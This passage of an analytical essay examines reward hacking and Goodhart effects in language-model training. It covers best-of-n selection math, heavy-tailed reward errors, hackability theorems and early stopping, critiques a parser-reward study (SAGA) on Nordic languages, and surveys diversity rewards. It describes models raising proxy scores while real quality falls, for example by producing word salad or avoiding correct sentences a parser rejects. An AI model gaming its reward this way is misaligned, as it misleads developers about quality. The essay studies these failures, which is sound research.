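A small calculation shows how large the regressional effect is by itself. Suppose the score is M = G + ξ, where the quality G and the error ξ are independent and each has a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). An output of average quality then has G = 0. Because the variances add, M has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

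The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.51 on average. The best-scoring of 100 outputs therefore has an expected score of 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.55. Quality and error enter the score in exactly the same way, so each should account for half of it:

E[G | M = m] = m / 2

The expected quality of the winner is therefore about 1.77, so half of the apparent gain of 3.55 is real. Selecting by the score does no harm, because a higher score always means a higher expected quality. Choosing by quality directly would give 2.51, so choosing by the score achieves about 71% of what is possible. A developer can reasonably keep the winning text, but reporting an improvement of 3.55 would be a mistake.

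In general, the real share of the gain is Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)), which falls as the score gets noisier. If the error had nine times the variance of quality, the winner would have an expected score of 7.93 and an expected quality of 0.79.

Selection also weakens the correlation between score and quality, from 0.71 over all outputs to about 0.30 among the top 1% by score. Those top outputs have similar scores and differ mainly in how much of the score is error. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this case benign because expected quality keeps growing as the score threshold rises, even though the correlation goes to zero. They prove that this remains true when quality and error are correlated, provided that both are normally distributed and quality varies more than error. A weaker correlation among the top-scoring outputs is therefore not evidence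 that the text is getting worse.

### When word salad scores highest

Now suppose that for 99% of a model's outputs, score and quality are equal and follow a standard normal distribution. The other 1% are strings of unrelated words, with a score of 4 and a quality of −5. Vocabulary scores might behave like this, since they favour random lists of words.

If the developer draws n outputs, the chance that none of them is word salad is 0.99ⁿ. In that case the winner's score and quality both equal the largest of n normal draws, whose average is eₙ. If there is any word salad, it almost always wins, because an ordinary output scores above 4 only about once in 32,000 times. So, for moderate n,

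E[G] ≈ 0.99ⁿ × eₙ − 5 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

E[M] ≈ 0.99ⁿ × eₙ + 4 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

For n = 10, the chance of avoiding word salad is 0.904 and eₙ is 1.54, so expected quality is about 0.9. For n = 100, eₙ rises to 2.51, but the chance of avoiding word salad falls to 0.366 and expected quality drops to −2.25. The table compares this model with the one in which the error is independent.

| Outputs drawn | Score with independent error | Quality with independent error | Score with word salad | Quality with word salad |
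|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| 8 | 2.01 | 1.01 | 1.62 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.77 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 3.45 | −2.25 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 4.01 | −4.71 |

Quality is highest at eight draws. From about 37 draws onwards, the winner is worse on average than an output picked at random. The score rises the whole time, so a developer who looks only at the score will see steady progress. (With tens of thousands of draws, an ordinary text scoring above 4 would usually turn up and quality would recover, but only because a normal distribution has no upper limit.)

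Checking beforehand that the score correlates with quality can miss the problem, because a correlation weights each kind of text by how often the model writes it. Word salad makes up only 1% of the model's outputs, but 63% of the winners of best-of-100 sampling. On human essays, which contain no word salad, the correlation would be a perfect 1. A sample of 50 of the model's own outputs would have a 61% chance of containing no word salad, and the correlation would then also be 1. Even in a very large sample with 1% word salad, the correlation would be 0.66, only slightly lower than the harmless model's 0.71.

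Selecting by score can also favor bad outputs that are less extreme than word salad. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. Two are common, each with a probability of 0.49, and have qualities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a probability of 0.02 and a quality of 0.4. The reward is a weighted average of quality and an irrelevant feature. The three outputs receive rewards of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64 respectively, so the worst output has the highest reward. The correlation between reward and quality is still about 0.88 under the starting model. With best-of-n sampling, expected quality would rise from 0.74 for one draw to 0.84 for four, then fall to 0.47 for 100.

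### How far best-of-n sampling moves the output

Best-of-n sampling leaves the model unchanged but changes the distribution of its outputs. The usual formula for its KL divergence from the starting model π₀ is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

with natural logarithms. To derive it, give every output a rank u between 0 for the lowest score and 1 for the highest, so that ranks are spread evenly under π₀. The best of n outputs has a rank below u only if all n do, which has a probability of uⁿ. Its density is therefore n·uⁿ⁻¹, compared with a density of 1 under π₀. The KL divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over the selected outputs. Since the average of log u is −1/n for these outputs, the result is log n − (n − 1)/n. It grows slowly, from 1.4 at n = 10 to 3.6 at n = 100 and 5.9 at n = 1,000.

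The formula is exact if the scores are continuous, so that two draws never tie. A language model with a maximum output length has only finitely many outputs. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is then only an upper bound. The bound is close to the true value if every output has probability at most δ, where n²δ is far below 1, because the n draws will then rarely include the same text twice. Long stories should easily meet this condition, but one-word answers won't. In the paper's counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, and the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, however large n becomes.

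The formula does not depend on quality. At n = 100, both models have moved about 3.6 from where they started, although quality has risen in the model with independent error and collapsed in the model with word salad.

### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

Developers hope that a KL penalty will keep the model where the reward is accurate. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can fail completely if the reward is heavy-tailed. A reward is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t, so extreme values are not very rare.

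Their theorem assumes that the reward of π₀'s outputs has a heavy tail and a finite mean. For any target average reward and any KL limit above zero, there is then a policy that meets both. Such a policy can raise the probability of scoring above a high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c. The average reward rises by roughly c or more, since a reward of at least t now occurs c/t of the time. The policy's KL divergence from π₀ is slightly less than (c/t) × log(c/(t·p)), where p is the original probability of exceeding t. With a heavy tail, this divergence approaches zero as t grows.

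Suppose p = 1/t³ and c = 10. For t = 1,000, the policy raises the probability from one in a billion to one in a hundred, with a KL divergence of about 0.15. For t = 1,000,000, the KL divergence is only 0.0003, and the average reward still rises by at least 10. With a normal distribution, the KL divergence would grow with t instead.

If quality has a light tail, a policy so close to π₀ can't be much better than π₀, so nearly all the extra reward must be error. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic, but they mean only that the text is no better than before training, whereas the text in the word-salad example became much worse.

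The theorem shows that these policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary penalty, reward and KL divergence would more likely rise together. The result also can't apply to a score with an upper limit, such as TTR, MATTR or parse success. It could more plausibly apply to MTLD, which has no upper limit, but a score without a limit doesn't necessarily have a heavy tail.

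Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The results mostly suggested light tails, although Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 in reward. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it doesn't rule out a heavy tail.

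The same paper has a more encouraging theorem for light-tailed errors. If the error is also independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, the expected quality of the best policy grows without limit as the penalty shrinks. Yet *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had found that quality eventually falls. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors of real reward models depend on quality.

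Kwa and colleagues give an example of how much it matters that a score's error is independent of quality. Suppose that quality is normally distributed and that a score is exactly right for very good and very bad texts, but adds a normal error with mean 0 and variance 4 for middling texts, whose quality lies between −1 and 1. The score is unbiased at every level of quality and has no heavy tail. Yet an extremely high score almost always belongs to a middling text with a large positive error, because such errors are far more common than texts good enough to earn that score. Kwa and colleagues state that expected quality approaches 0 as the score rises. The limit should be 1, since the better middling texts need less error to reach a given score, but it remains true that past some point a higher score no longer brings better text.

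Earlier work, including *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, assumed that a score's error is independent of quality. It found that normally distributed errors do little harm, but that an error with a heavier tail than quality can make the top-scoring texts worse as their scores rise. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises the pattern: the heavier the error's tail relative to that of quality, the worse the outlook. Majka and El-Mhamdi examined heavy-tailed errors that depend on quality. In their example, the lowest possible quality is 0 and the worst texts tend to have the largest errors. Expected quality falls to 0 as the score rises, but it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. One constructed example doesn't establish a general rule, but it does show that to predict the damage, a developer has to know which texts the score gets wrong as well as how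 heavy the error's tail is.

### Whether any score is safe to optimise

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines which scores would be completely safe to optimize as proxies for quality. It calls a proxy hackable if there are two policies where one has the higher expected proxy reward and the other has the higher expected true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and a change of policy that raises the expected proxy reward can never lower quality.

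Their main theorem is that this almost never happens when the set of policies is rich enough. If the set includes every small adjustment of some policy's probabilities, an unhackable proxy must either give all policies the same value or rank them exactly as the true reward does. Considering only policies that are nearly the best by the proxy doesn't help, because they too can vary by small adjustments. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action.

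A score can rank every text correctly and still be hackable. Suppose three texts have qualities of 0, 1 and 3 and scores of 0, 2 and 3. A policy that always writes the middle text has an expected score of 2 and an expected quality of 1. A policy that writes the worst and best texts equally often has an expected score and an expected quality of 1.5. The first policy therefore has the higher expected score, although the second produces better text on average. This can happen because a policy's expected score is an average over its outputs, so the distances between scores matter as well as their order.

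Skalse and colleagues found that for a finite list of policies, such as ten saved checkpoints, a proxy can be unhackable without matching the true ranking. They claimed that such a proxy always exists if at least two policies behave differently, but that condition is too weak, because with exactly two policies, any score that tells them apart must rank them either in order of quality or in reverse. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by requiring that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each one takes each action in each state, don't all lie on one line. The corrected theorem guarantees only that some unhackable proxy exists for the list, and a developer has no reason to assume that it is MATTR.

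Skalse and colleagues illustrate the finite case with a robot that cleans some of three equally important rooms. A reward for cleaning two of the rooms is unhackable, but a reward for cleaning only one is hackable, because the robot would then prefer cleaning that room to cleaning both of the others. Similarly, a text might be judged on three equally important properties, such as grammar, clarity and accuracy, each of which it either has or lacks. A score for grammar alone would favour a grammatical text that is unclear and inaccurate over a clear, accurate one with a grammatical mistake.

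Adding more scores may not close the gap between score and quality. According to *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), Wang and Huang proved that an agent optimising a finite number of evaluation dimensions must put too little effort into the aspects of quality that the evaluation leaves out. For example, a reward that combines a parser with MATTR doesn't measure whether a story makes sense.

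None of this shows how likely or how large the harm would be. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, and acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, since it counts a pair of policies even if training would never move from one to the other. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition closer to a developer's concerns. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under a starting policy, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under that policy. By this standard, choosing the highest-scoring of 100 outputs is harmless when the error is independent, but it counts as hacking if 1% of the outputs are word salad, even though the score's initial correlation with the true reward was 0.66.

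### Stopping before quality falls

If quality rises before it falls, a developer could stop training in time. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) worked out when to stop. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state. The possible points form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in that space. Training moves the point in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest. While the point is inside the solid, the true reward also rises if the angle between the proxy and true reward directions is less than 90 degrees. Once the point reaches a face, it can only move along that face, which may lower the true reward.

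Their stopping rule needs an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy and true reward vectors, after both are projected onto the directions in which policies can vary. Training should stop when the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance moved falls below sin θ times the length of the projected proxy vector. This guarantees that the true reward has not started to fall by then, but only if the actual angle is no larger than θ.

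Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial environments, such as grids and trees, with many pairs of true and proxy rewards. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The rule prevented every such drop, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It has to allow for every possible true reward within the angle θ, so it often stops while the actual true reward is still rising. The experiments didn't involve language models, and the 19.3% depends on how the researchers generated the environments and rewards.

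The bound would be very hard to obtain for text. If each complete text counts as a single action, the cosine of the angle θ is the correlation between score and quality over all possible texts, weighted equally no matter how unlikely a model is to write them. Nearly all possible strings of words are gibberish, so a correlation measured on readable prose is weak evidence about θ.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about limits on optimisation. A sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy does worse than a policy chosen without any information about the goal, unless the designers have specified the proxy with an astronomical number of bits. But even a few bits are enough to specify some proxy that lets an agent improve on present performance, if its capabilities are limited enough. The paper calls this Goldilocks' law. The result requires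 a technical condition and doesn't identify the right limit for any particular proxy. In the word-salad example the right limit was eight draws, but finding it required knowing how often word salad occurs and how bad it is, neither of which can be determined from the scores.

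## Training on a parser's verdict in Danish, Icelandic and Norwegian

Karwowski and colleagues knew the true reward in their artificial environments, so they could see when training began to do harm. A team that trains a language model on a parser's verdicts doesn't know the true reward and must rely on other parsers and on readers. Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues trained on a parser's verdicts in Danish, Icelandic and Norwegian with SAGA, a method that rewards parse quality and MATTR together.

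The researchers used parsers because preference training usually needs large collections of human judgements, which scarcely exist for a language like Icelandic. Parsers are available because linguists have spent decades annotating sentences to train them on. The main model was GPT-SW3-1.3B, a Nordic language model with 1.3 billion parameters. Icelandic made up only 2.7% of its original training text, and the model often continues an Icelandic sentence in the wrong grammatical case.

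### The two reward formulas

The Danish and Norwegian rewards use parsers from spaCy, a software library. They count a sentence as valid only if it has at least five tokens and its parse has a single verb as the root and a nominal subject. The Icelandic reward uses Greynir, a parser with an explicit grammar that rejects errors of case and agreement, and counts a sentence as valid if Greynir returns a tree for it.

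A continuation with no valid sentence receives a reward of −1. Otherwise, the Danish and Norwegian reward is

R = 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.5c + 0.3d + 0.2m)

where c is the share of sentences that are valid, m is MATTR, and d is the average dependency depth of the valid sentences, divided by five and capped at 1. The Icelandic reward is

R = 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × c × s̄) + 0.2m

Here s̄ is the average of 1/(1 + e^(−s/50)) over the parsed sentences, where s is Greynir's own score for its analysis of each sentence. A score of 0 counts as 0.5 and a score of 50 as 0.73.

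The Danish formula rewards nesting. In an English equivalent, "The cat sat on the mat" has a depth of 2 and scores 0.893. "She knew that the cat sat on the mat" has a depth of 3 and scores 0.929. "You said that she knew that the cat sat on the mat" scores 0.953, even though it repeats more words than the second sentence. These scores use the plain type-token ratio because the texts are so short. Each extra level, up to five, adds 0.03, as much as a rise of 0.30 in MATTR. This is an inference from the formula, not a finding about what the trained models wrote.

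### How a pair reaches training

For each prompt, the model writes several continuations. The one with the highest reward becomes the preferred text, and the lower-scoring one whose reward is closest to μ − 2σ becomes the rejected text, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt. The researchers keep the pair only if the two rewards differ by at least δ, which is 0.15 for Danish and Icelandic and 0.10 for Norwegian. They then train the model on the remaining pairs with DPO. The resulting model can write the continuations for another round.

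The filter is meant to remove pairs whose order a small parser error could reverse. Judging from the formulas, it also seems to determine what the model learns. Suppose six of eight Danish continuations have rewards of 0.9 and the other two contain no valid sentence. Then μ − 2σ is about −1.2, so the rejected text is one of the two failures. Its reward is 1.9 below that of the chosen text, a gap more than twelve times the threshold. Two continuations that differ only in MATTR differ in reward by at most 0.10 under the Danish formula, so the filter would discard them. In Icelandic, their MATTR values would have to be at least 0.75 apart for the filter to keep them.

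Most surviving pairs therefore probably contrast a text that has a valid sentence with one that has none. This distinction is nearly the same as the paper's measure of parse success, which is the share of continuations with at least one valid sentence. The other terms in the reward matter mainly when several continuations have valid sentences and one must be chosen as the preferred text.

Some runs add a further term to the DPO loss to keep the preferred text from becoming less likely. The term, which the paper calls BAPO after an earlier method, is

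λ × max(0, log π₀(y|x) − log π(y|x))

for a preferred continuation y of prompt x. It is zero as long as the trained model π gives y at least the probability that the starting model π₀ did. Danish and Norwegian training used a weight λ of 0.05, and the main Icelandic run left the term out.

### Three checks for reward hacking

The researchers check each trained model for three symptoms. One is a fall in MATTR of more than 0.10 from the base model. Another is a repetition rate above 0.15, meaning that more than 15% of the four-word sequences in a continuation are repeats. The remaining check compares the reward parser with the second parser, Stanza:

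gap = share of sentences the reward parser accepts − (0.6c + 0.4d)

with c and d now computed from Stanza's analyses. A gap above 0.20 counts as a sign that the model is exploiting the reward parser.

The MATTR check is of little use for SAGA, because SAGA's reward includes a diversity term that already discourages the drop in lexical diversity the check would detect. It is more useful for models trained without that term.

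The gap's formula gives it a less obvious weakness. If a model wrote only sentences like "The cat sat on the mat", both parsers might accept every one, yet c would be 1 and d would be 0.4, giving a gap of 0.24 and a warning of reward hacking. Deeper sentences would shrink the gap even if the parsers agreed just as often as before. Since the Danish and Norwegian reward also increases with depth, training can shrink the gap directly.

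A low gap can also mean that both parsers reject the text. One Norwegian experiment added a round of supervised fine-tuning before DPO, with a KL penalty of varying weight. Parse success fell from 94.5% without this step to 28.8% with the weakest penalty, while the gap fell from 0.156 to 0.016. Judging these models by the gap alone would therefore favor the one with the lowest parse success.

### The Icelandic comparison

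For Icelandic, the gap is already 0.465 in the base model, which the researchers attribute to Stanza's training on texts from the tenth to the eighteenth century. They therefore use a different rule for Icelandic and flag a model if its success is higher than the base model's under Greynir but lower under Stanza.

The paper compared SAGA with three other methods. Ordinary DPO used fixed pairs of correct and deliberately corrupted sentences. The other two, GRPO and sDPO, were online methods that used Greynir as the reward parser. The sDPO method is a version of DPO that weights each pair by the preferred text's score. The table also includes variants of SAGA from the paper's ablations. Greynir's figures come from 200 prompts and Stanza's from 400.

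| Icelandic training | Success under Greynir, the reward parser (%) | Success under Stanza (%) | Meets the rule for reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 70.4 | 75.8 | – |
| DPO on corrupted sentences | 59.7 | 76.5 | No |
| GRPO | 74.8 | 74.8 | Yes |
| sDPO | 82.7 | 71.8 | Yes |
| SAGA, one pass | 88.7 | 80.3 | No |
| SAGA, two passes | 85.4 | 72.0 | Yes |
| SAGA, one pass with BAPO | 85.1 | 75.3 | Yes |
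| SAGA's pair generation without filters or BAPO | 85.6 | 80.8 | No |

Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues conclude that the online methods exploit the Icelandic reward and that SAGA does not. The clearest example of over-optimisation is the sDPO result described earlier. But SAGA's second pass has almost the same final score under Stanza, 72.0%, so it also meets the rule for reward hacking. The version with BAPO narrowly meets it too. The paper doesn't mark either as reward hacking.

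The filter also doesn't explain why the first pass did well. Without it, Stanza's figure was slightly higher, at 80.8%. In a separate set of shorter runs that all used BAPO, filter thresholds of 0.10 and 0.15 lowered Stanza's figure to 74.0% and 74.8%, below the base model, and a threshold of 0.20 gave 79.8%. The BAPO term complicates that comparison, but the paper's results don't support the claim that filtering protected the Icelandic model.

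Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. GRPO's one-point fall under Stanza is four continuations out of 400. Assuming independent samples, the standard error of a difference between two models is about three points, so neither sDPO's fall from the base model nor SAGA's 4.5-point rise is decisive by itself. The 8.5-point gap between sDPO and SAGA's first pass is harder to attribute to sampling. SAGA gained an average of 3.3 points over the base model across three runs, which suggests that its improvement under Stanza is real but smaller than the main result.

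Greynir rejected 11.7% of 300 correct modern Icelandic sentences, mostly verbless fragments from parliamentary records, so human text would score around 88%. SAGA reached 88.7% in one pass. A second pass may have done harm because the model could raise its score further mainly by avoiding correct sentences that Greynir can't parse. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since a continuation can contain several sentences and only one of them has to be valid.

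A large increase in the reward is also not good evidence that a model has improved. When the researchers applied SAGA to other models, Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model without Nordic pretraining, had the biggest Icelandic gain, rising from 55.0% to 86.6% under Greynir. However, its gap was 0.563, well above those of the other model families, and the researchers flagged it.

They also describe a smaller experiment in which GRPO and sDPO reached a training reward of about 0.67 but scored 0.61 to 0.62 on new prompts. They call this over-optimisation, but the same parser produced both scores, so the drop looks more like overfitting to the training prompts.

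### Danish with and without MATTR in the reward

Danish was easier. Parse success rose from 69% to 87.3% after the first pass, 93.8% after the second and 96.9% after the fourth, the last figure being an average over six runs. Under Stanza, the rate rose from 86% to 99% by the second pass. DPO, GRPO and sDPO never exceeded 88% under Stanza, and the researchers flagged two of them.

They then removed parts of SAGA to see what each one did. The table includes perplexity, which measures how well the trained model predicts 500 held-out Wikipedia sentences. Lower is better, and a rise suggests the model has become somewhat worse at predicting ordinary prose.

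| Danish training | Parse success under spaCy (%) | Perplexity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SAGA, four passes | 99.5 | 19.8 | 0.10 |
| Without MATTR in the reward | 98.5 | 32.5 | 0.22 |
| Without the filter on reward gaps | 95.5 | 32.7 | 0.09 |
| Valid or invalid as the only signal | 69.0 | 54.3 | 0.29 |

Without MATTR, the diversity term, the model still produced a valid sentence 98.5% of the time, a loss of one point, or two continuations out of 200. But perplexity rose from 19.8 to 32.5 and the gap from 0.10 to 0.22, enough for the researchers to flag the run. MATTR apparently protected something that parse success doesn't measure. We can't tell what from the gap alone, because it rises both when Stanza rejects more sentences and when it finds shallower ones.

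In a separate Danish run labelled "parse only" in the paper's main results, success fell to 61.0% and MATTR fell from 0.903 to 0.831. That result and the perplexity of 32.5 don't show that dropping MATTR ruined the model's grammar. A further run in the ablation table, which used the parse score alone, had a success rate of 77.0% and a perplexity of only 12.2, the lowest of any Danish variant. Low perplexity doesn't guarantee good output, though. That run still had a gap of 0.27, while the run without the filter had the smallest gap in the table despite a perplexity as high as that of the run without MATTR.

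Using only valid-or-invalid verdicts did the most damage. MATTR fell from 0.90 to 0.66, and almost a third of the four-word sequences were repeats. The verdicts didn't distinguish between valid continuations, so a repetitive text could be preferred as easily as a good one. This is the paper's best evidence that a graded reward with a diversity term is safer than a bare verdict, although the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from MATTR.

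The full method's 99.5% also came from a lucky run, 2.6 points above the average of the six runs, which had a standard deviation of 1.1. The run without the filter scored 4 points below that result but only 1.4 below the average, and the run without MATTR scored slightly above the average. The differences in perplexity are large enough to take more seriously.

In Swedish, too, models with similar parse success differed in fluency. Training from the base model reached 97.5% parse success with a perplexity of 41.7, while training from a Danish SAGA model reached 97.0% with a perplexity of 29.7. The untrained model's perplexity was 29.8.

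### How independent Stanza is

MATTR rose from 0.840 to 0.912 in Icelandic and from 0.900 to 0.929 in Norwegian. Because MATTR was part of the reward, the rise shows only that the model did not get its parse success by repeating itself every few words. Norwegian four-word repetition fell from 0.022 to 0.003, which supports the same conclusion.

Stanza's figures deserve more weight, but it shares more with the reward parsers than the word "independent" suggests. The paper states that Stanza was trained on different data, which is true for Icelandic. For Danish, the researchers' spaCy parser was trained on the Danish Dependency Treebank, and DaNLP's *Dependency Parsing & Noun Phrase Chunking*, part of the documentation for a Danish language toolkit, lists the same treebank as the training data for Stanza's parser. Stanford NLP's *Model History* lists Stanza's Norwegian model under the Bokmål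 treebank, presumably the one used to train the Norwegian spaCy parser. Unless the researchers used non-standard versions of Stanza, its Danish and Norwegian parsers were trained on many of the same examples as the reward parsers and may well make many of the same mistakes.

The researchers also apply the same validity test to Stanza's analyses, which requires a verb as the root, a nominal subject and at least five tokens. "The cats sits on the mat" would pass if the parser recognised the subject and the verb. The rise to 99% in Danish is therefore good evidence that the model learned to write complete clauses, but only weak evidence that it stopped making mistakes within them.

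The same limitation matters more in Icelandic. Greynir rewards correct case and agreement, but the test applied to Stanza's output requires neither. Stanza can detect a model that has stopped writing full clauses, but it can't confirm that the cases are right. So the fall under sDPO suggests fewer complete clauses, which is still damage, but not necessarily more of the errors Greynir detects. In another check, the share of forms found in BÍN, a database of Icelandic inflected forms, rose by 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant. Even a form in the database can be in the wrong case for its sentence.

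The Icelandic settings, including the threshold, the weight of BAPO and the number of passes, were chosen using Stanza's scores, which left much room for selection. Variants of SAGA scored from 72.0% to 80.8% under Stanza, and the main result, 80.3%, is near the top of that range. These were SAGA's own settings, so the comparison favours SAGA unless GRPO and sDPO were tuned similarly. The Danish and Norwegian settings were chosen using the reward parser's scores, so Stanza's figures for those languages are less affected by selection.

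A more suitable parser may have been available. Stanford NLP's *stanza-is*, the download page for Stanza's Icelandic models, lists a dependency parser labelled "modern" beside the historical one. Testing with the modern parser would have reduced the problem of old text. It would also have given a fairer comparison with sDPO if it had played no part in choosing the settings.

### What native speakers preferred

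The strongest evidence for SAGA comes from human judgments, which were not used in the reward. Native speakers saw a continuation from the base model and one from SAGA, in random order, and chose the better one or called a tie.

| Language | Pairs | Preference for SAGA, ties excluded | Change in rated grammaticality (5-point scale) | Change in rated fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 43 | 80% | +0.01 | +0.51 |
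| Danish | 44 | 69% | +0.70 | +0.50 |
| Norwegian | 49 | 60% | +0.12 | +0.12 |

Three speakers judged each Icelandic pair. Of their 129 judgements, 83 favoured SAGA, 21 favoured the base model and 25 were ties. Of the 132 Danish judgements, 59 favoured SAGA, 27 favoured the base model and more than a third were ties. The Danish speakers often disagreed with one another (Krippendorff's α was 0.12, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), but SAGA came out ahead whichever three of the five speakers were counted. Norwegian speakers rated the base model's grammaticality 4.70 out of 5, so it had little room to improve.

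Surprisingly, the rated grammaticality of the Icelandic text hardly changed, although success under Greynir rose by 18.3 points and speakers clearly preferred the new text. These ratings are weak evidence because the paper is inconsistent about whether they came from native speakers or a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. But another language model's ratings of 25 different pairs showed a similar pattern, with grammaticality up 0.04 and fluency up 0.84. That model had already given the base model 4.28 for grammaticality, so a ceiling effect may partly explain the small gain. SAGA seems to have made the Icelandic text better to read, but it is unclear whether it corrected the case and agreement errors that motivated the project.

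The Danish case is stronger, because the speakers rated the text higher for grammaticality as well as fluency. Some of the base model's errors were also easy to notice, such as a doubled article in one continuation and a switch to Swedish halfway through a sentence in another. In other cases, readers may have responded to content. Given a Norwegian prompt about the first thing a mother noticed, the base model only finished the verb, while SAGA went on to describe her coming into the living room after finding her son lifeless.

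These comparisons are all between SAGA and the base model. They support the claim that a parser-based reward can improve text without human preference labels, and the objections to Stanza don't undermine them. They don't show that readers would prefer SAGA to sDPO or GRPO. The evidence for that is still the disputed Icelandic parser scores.

### A loss in reading comprehension

SAGA's gains on other tasks are measured largely by the same scores. A smaller Danish model had not trained on summarising Wikipedia articles, but its parse success on that task rose from 50.5% to 99.0%. This does not show that the summaries were accurate, because a summary can parse perfectly and still misreport the article.

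On a set of Icelandic reading-comprehension questions, the share of answers that exactly matched the expected one fell from 24.5% to 14.3%. Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues describe this as a loss of factual recall and recommend SAGA mainly where surface grammar matters most. Exact match is a strict measure, and a model trained to write full clauses might lose marks for giving a correct answer in a sentence. Even so, the model lost about two-fifths of its exact matches, and the parser scores, MATTR and the repetition check would not have shown the loss.

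## Rewarding diversity directly

The MATTR term in SAGA's reward discourages a model from repeating itself within one text, but the model could still answer a prompt the same way every time. Training for quality often has that result. In *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to recommend a city to visit. After ordinary GRPO, it recommended Tokyo in 97 of 100 answers and New York in the other three.

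This happens because training raises the probability of answers that score above their group's average. If Tokyo scores slightly higher than Lisbon, each round makes Tokyo more likely, and nothing in the reward favours keeping Lisbon. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured the narrowing with NoveltyBench, a set of prompts that allow many answers. GRPO cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average number of different answers from 5.28 to 2.08. The share of distinct 4-grams fell only from 93.9% to 92.8%, so a developer who counted word sequences would hardly have noticed the narrowing.

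Narrow output is a nuisance for anyone who wants story ideas or hypotheses. It also matters in mathematics, where a second attempt at a problem helps only if it differs from the first. Researchers measure the benefit of extra attempts with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Some developers have therefore made diversity part of the reward.

### Scoring a group of outputs

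An answer is unusual only in comparison with others, so a diversity reward needs several outputs for the same prompt. GRPO already generates such a group. The developer measures the distance d between each pair of outputs, and can then score each output by its average distance from the rest:

div(yᵢ) = (1/(n − 1)) × Σ d(yᵢ, yⱼ)

where the sum runs over the other n − 1 outputs. Li and colleagues set d to 1 if a trained classifier judges that two outputs differ in meaning, and to 0 otherwise. In their example, a model writes four jokes about programming, and two of them play on the double meaning of "bug". Each "bug" joke differs from two of the other three, so it scores 2/3, while the remaining jokes score 1. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, use 1 − BLEU as the distance. They also have a separate score for mathematics, the share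 of a solution's formulas that appear in none of the other solutions.

An average can be high even if the model has only two answers, as long as they are far apart. When Chen and colleagues rewarded average distance in the city test, New Orleans and Asheville made up 85 of the 100 recommendations. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) avoids this by measuring each output's distance from its nearest neighbour, so that an exact duplicate scores zero:

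div(yᵢ) = min (1 − eᵢ·eⱼ)/2

Here eᵢ is the embedding of output i, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, scaled to length 1.

Chen and colleagues instead reward the volume that the embeddings span. They put the similarities between all pairs of outputs in a matrix L and add α log det(L + I) to the summed quality scores, where α is a weight and I is the identity matrix. For two outputs with similarity s, det L is 1 − s², which is 0 for duplicates and 1 for unrelated texts. Adding I keeps the logarithm finite. With this reward, the model recommended eleven cities, but four still accounted for 93 answers.

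### Ordinary answers and unusual nonsense

The developer must also decide how to combine diversity with quality. Suppose a model writes eight outputs. Six are good but ordinary, one is good and unusual, and one is unusual nonsense. The table compares three rewards for an output with quality q and diversity d: a weighted sum q + wd, where w is the weight on diversity; a product q × d; and a gated sum, in which an output earns diversity credit only if its quality is at least 0.5.

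| Output | Quality | Diversity | Sum, w = 1 | Sum, w = 3 | Product | Gated sum, w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good and ordinary | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 0.24 | 1.7 |
| Good and unusual | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 0.48 | 2.6 |
| Nonsense and unusual | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 0.09 | 0.1 |

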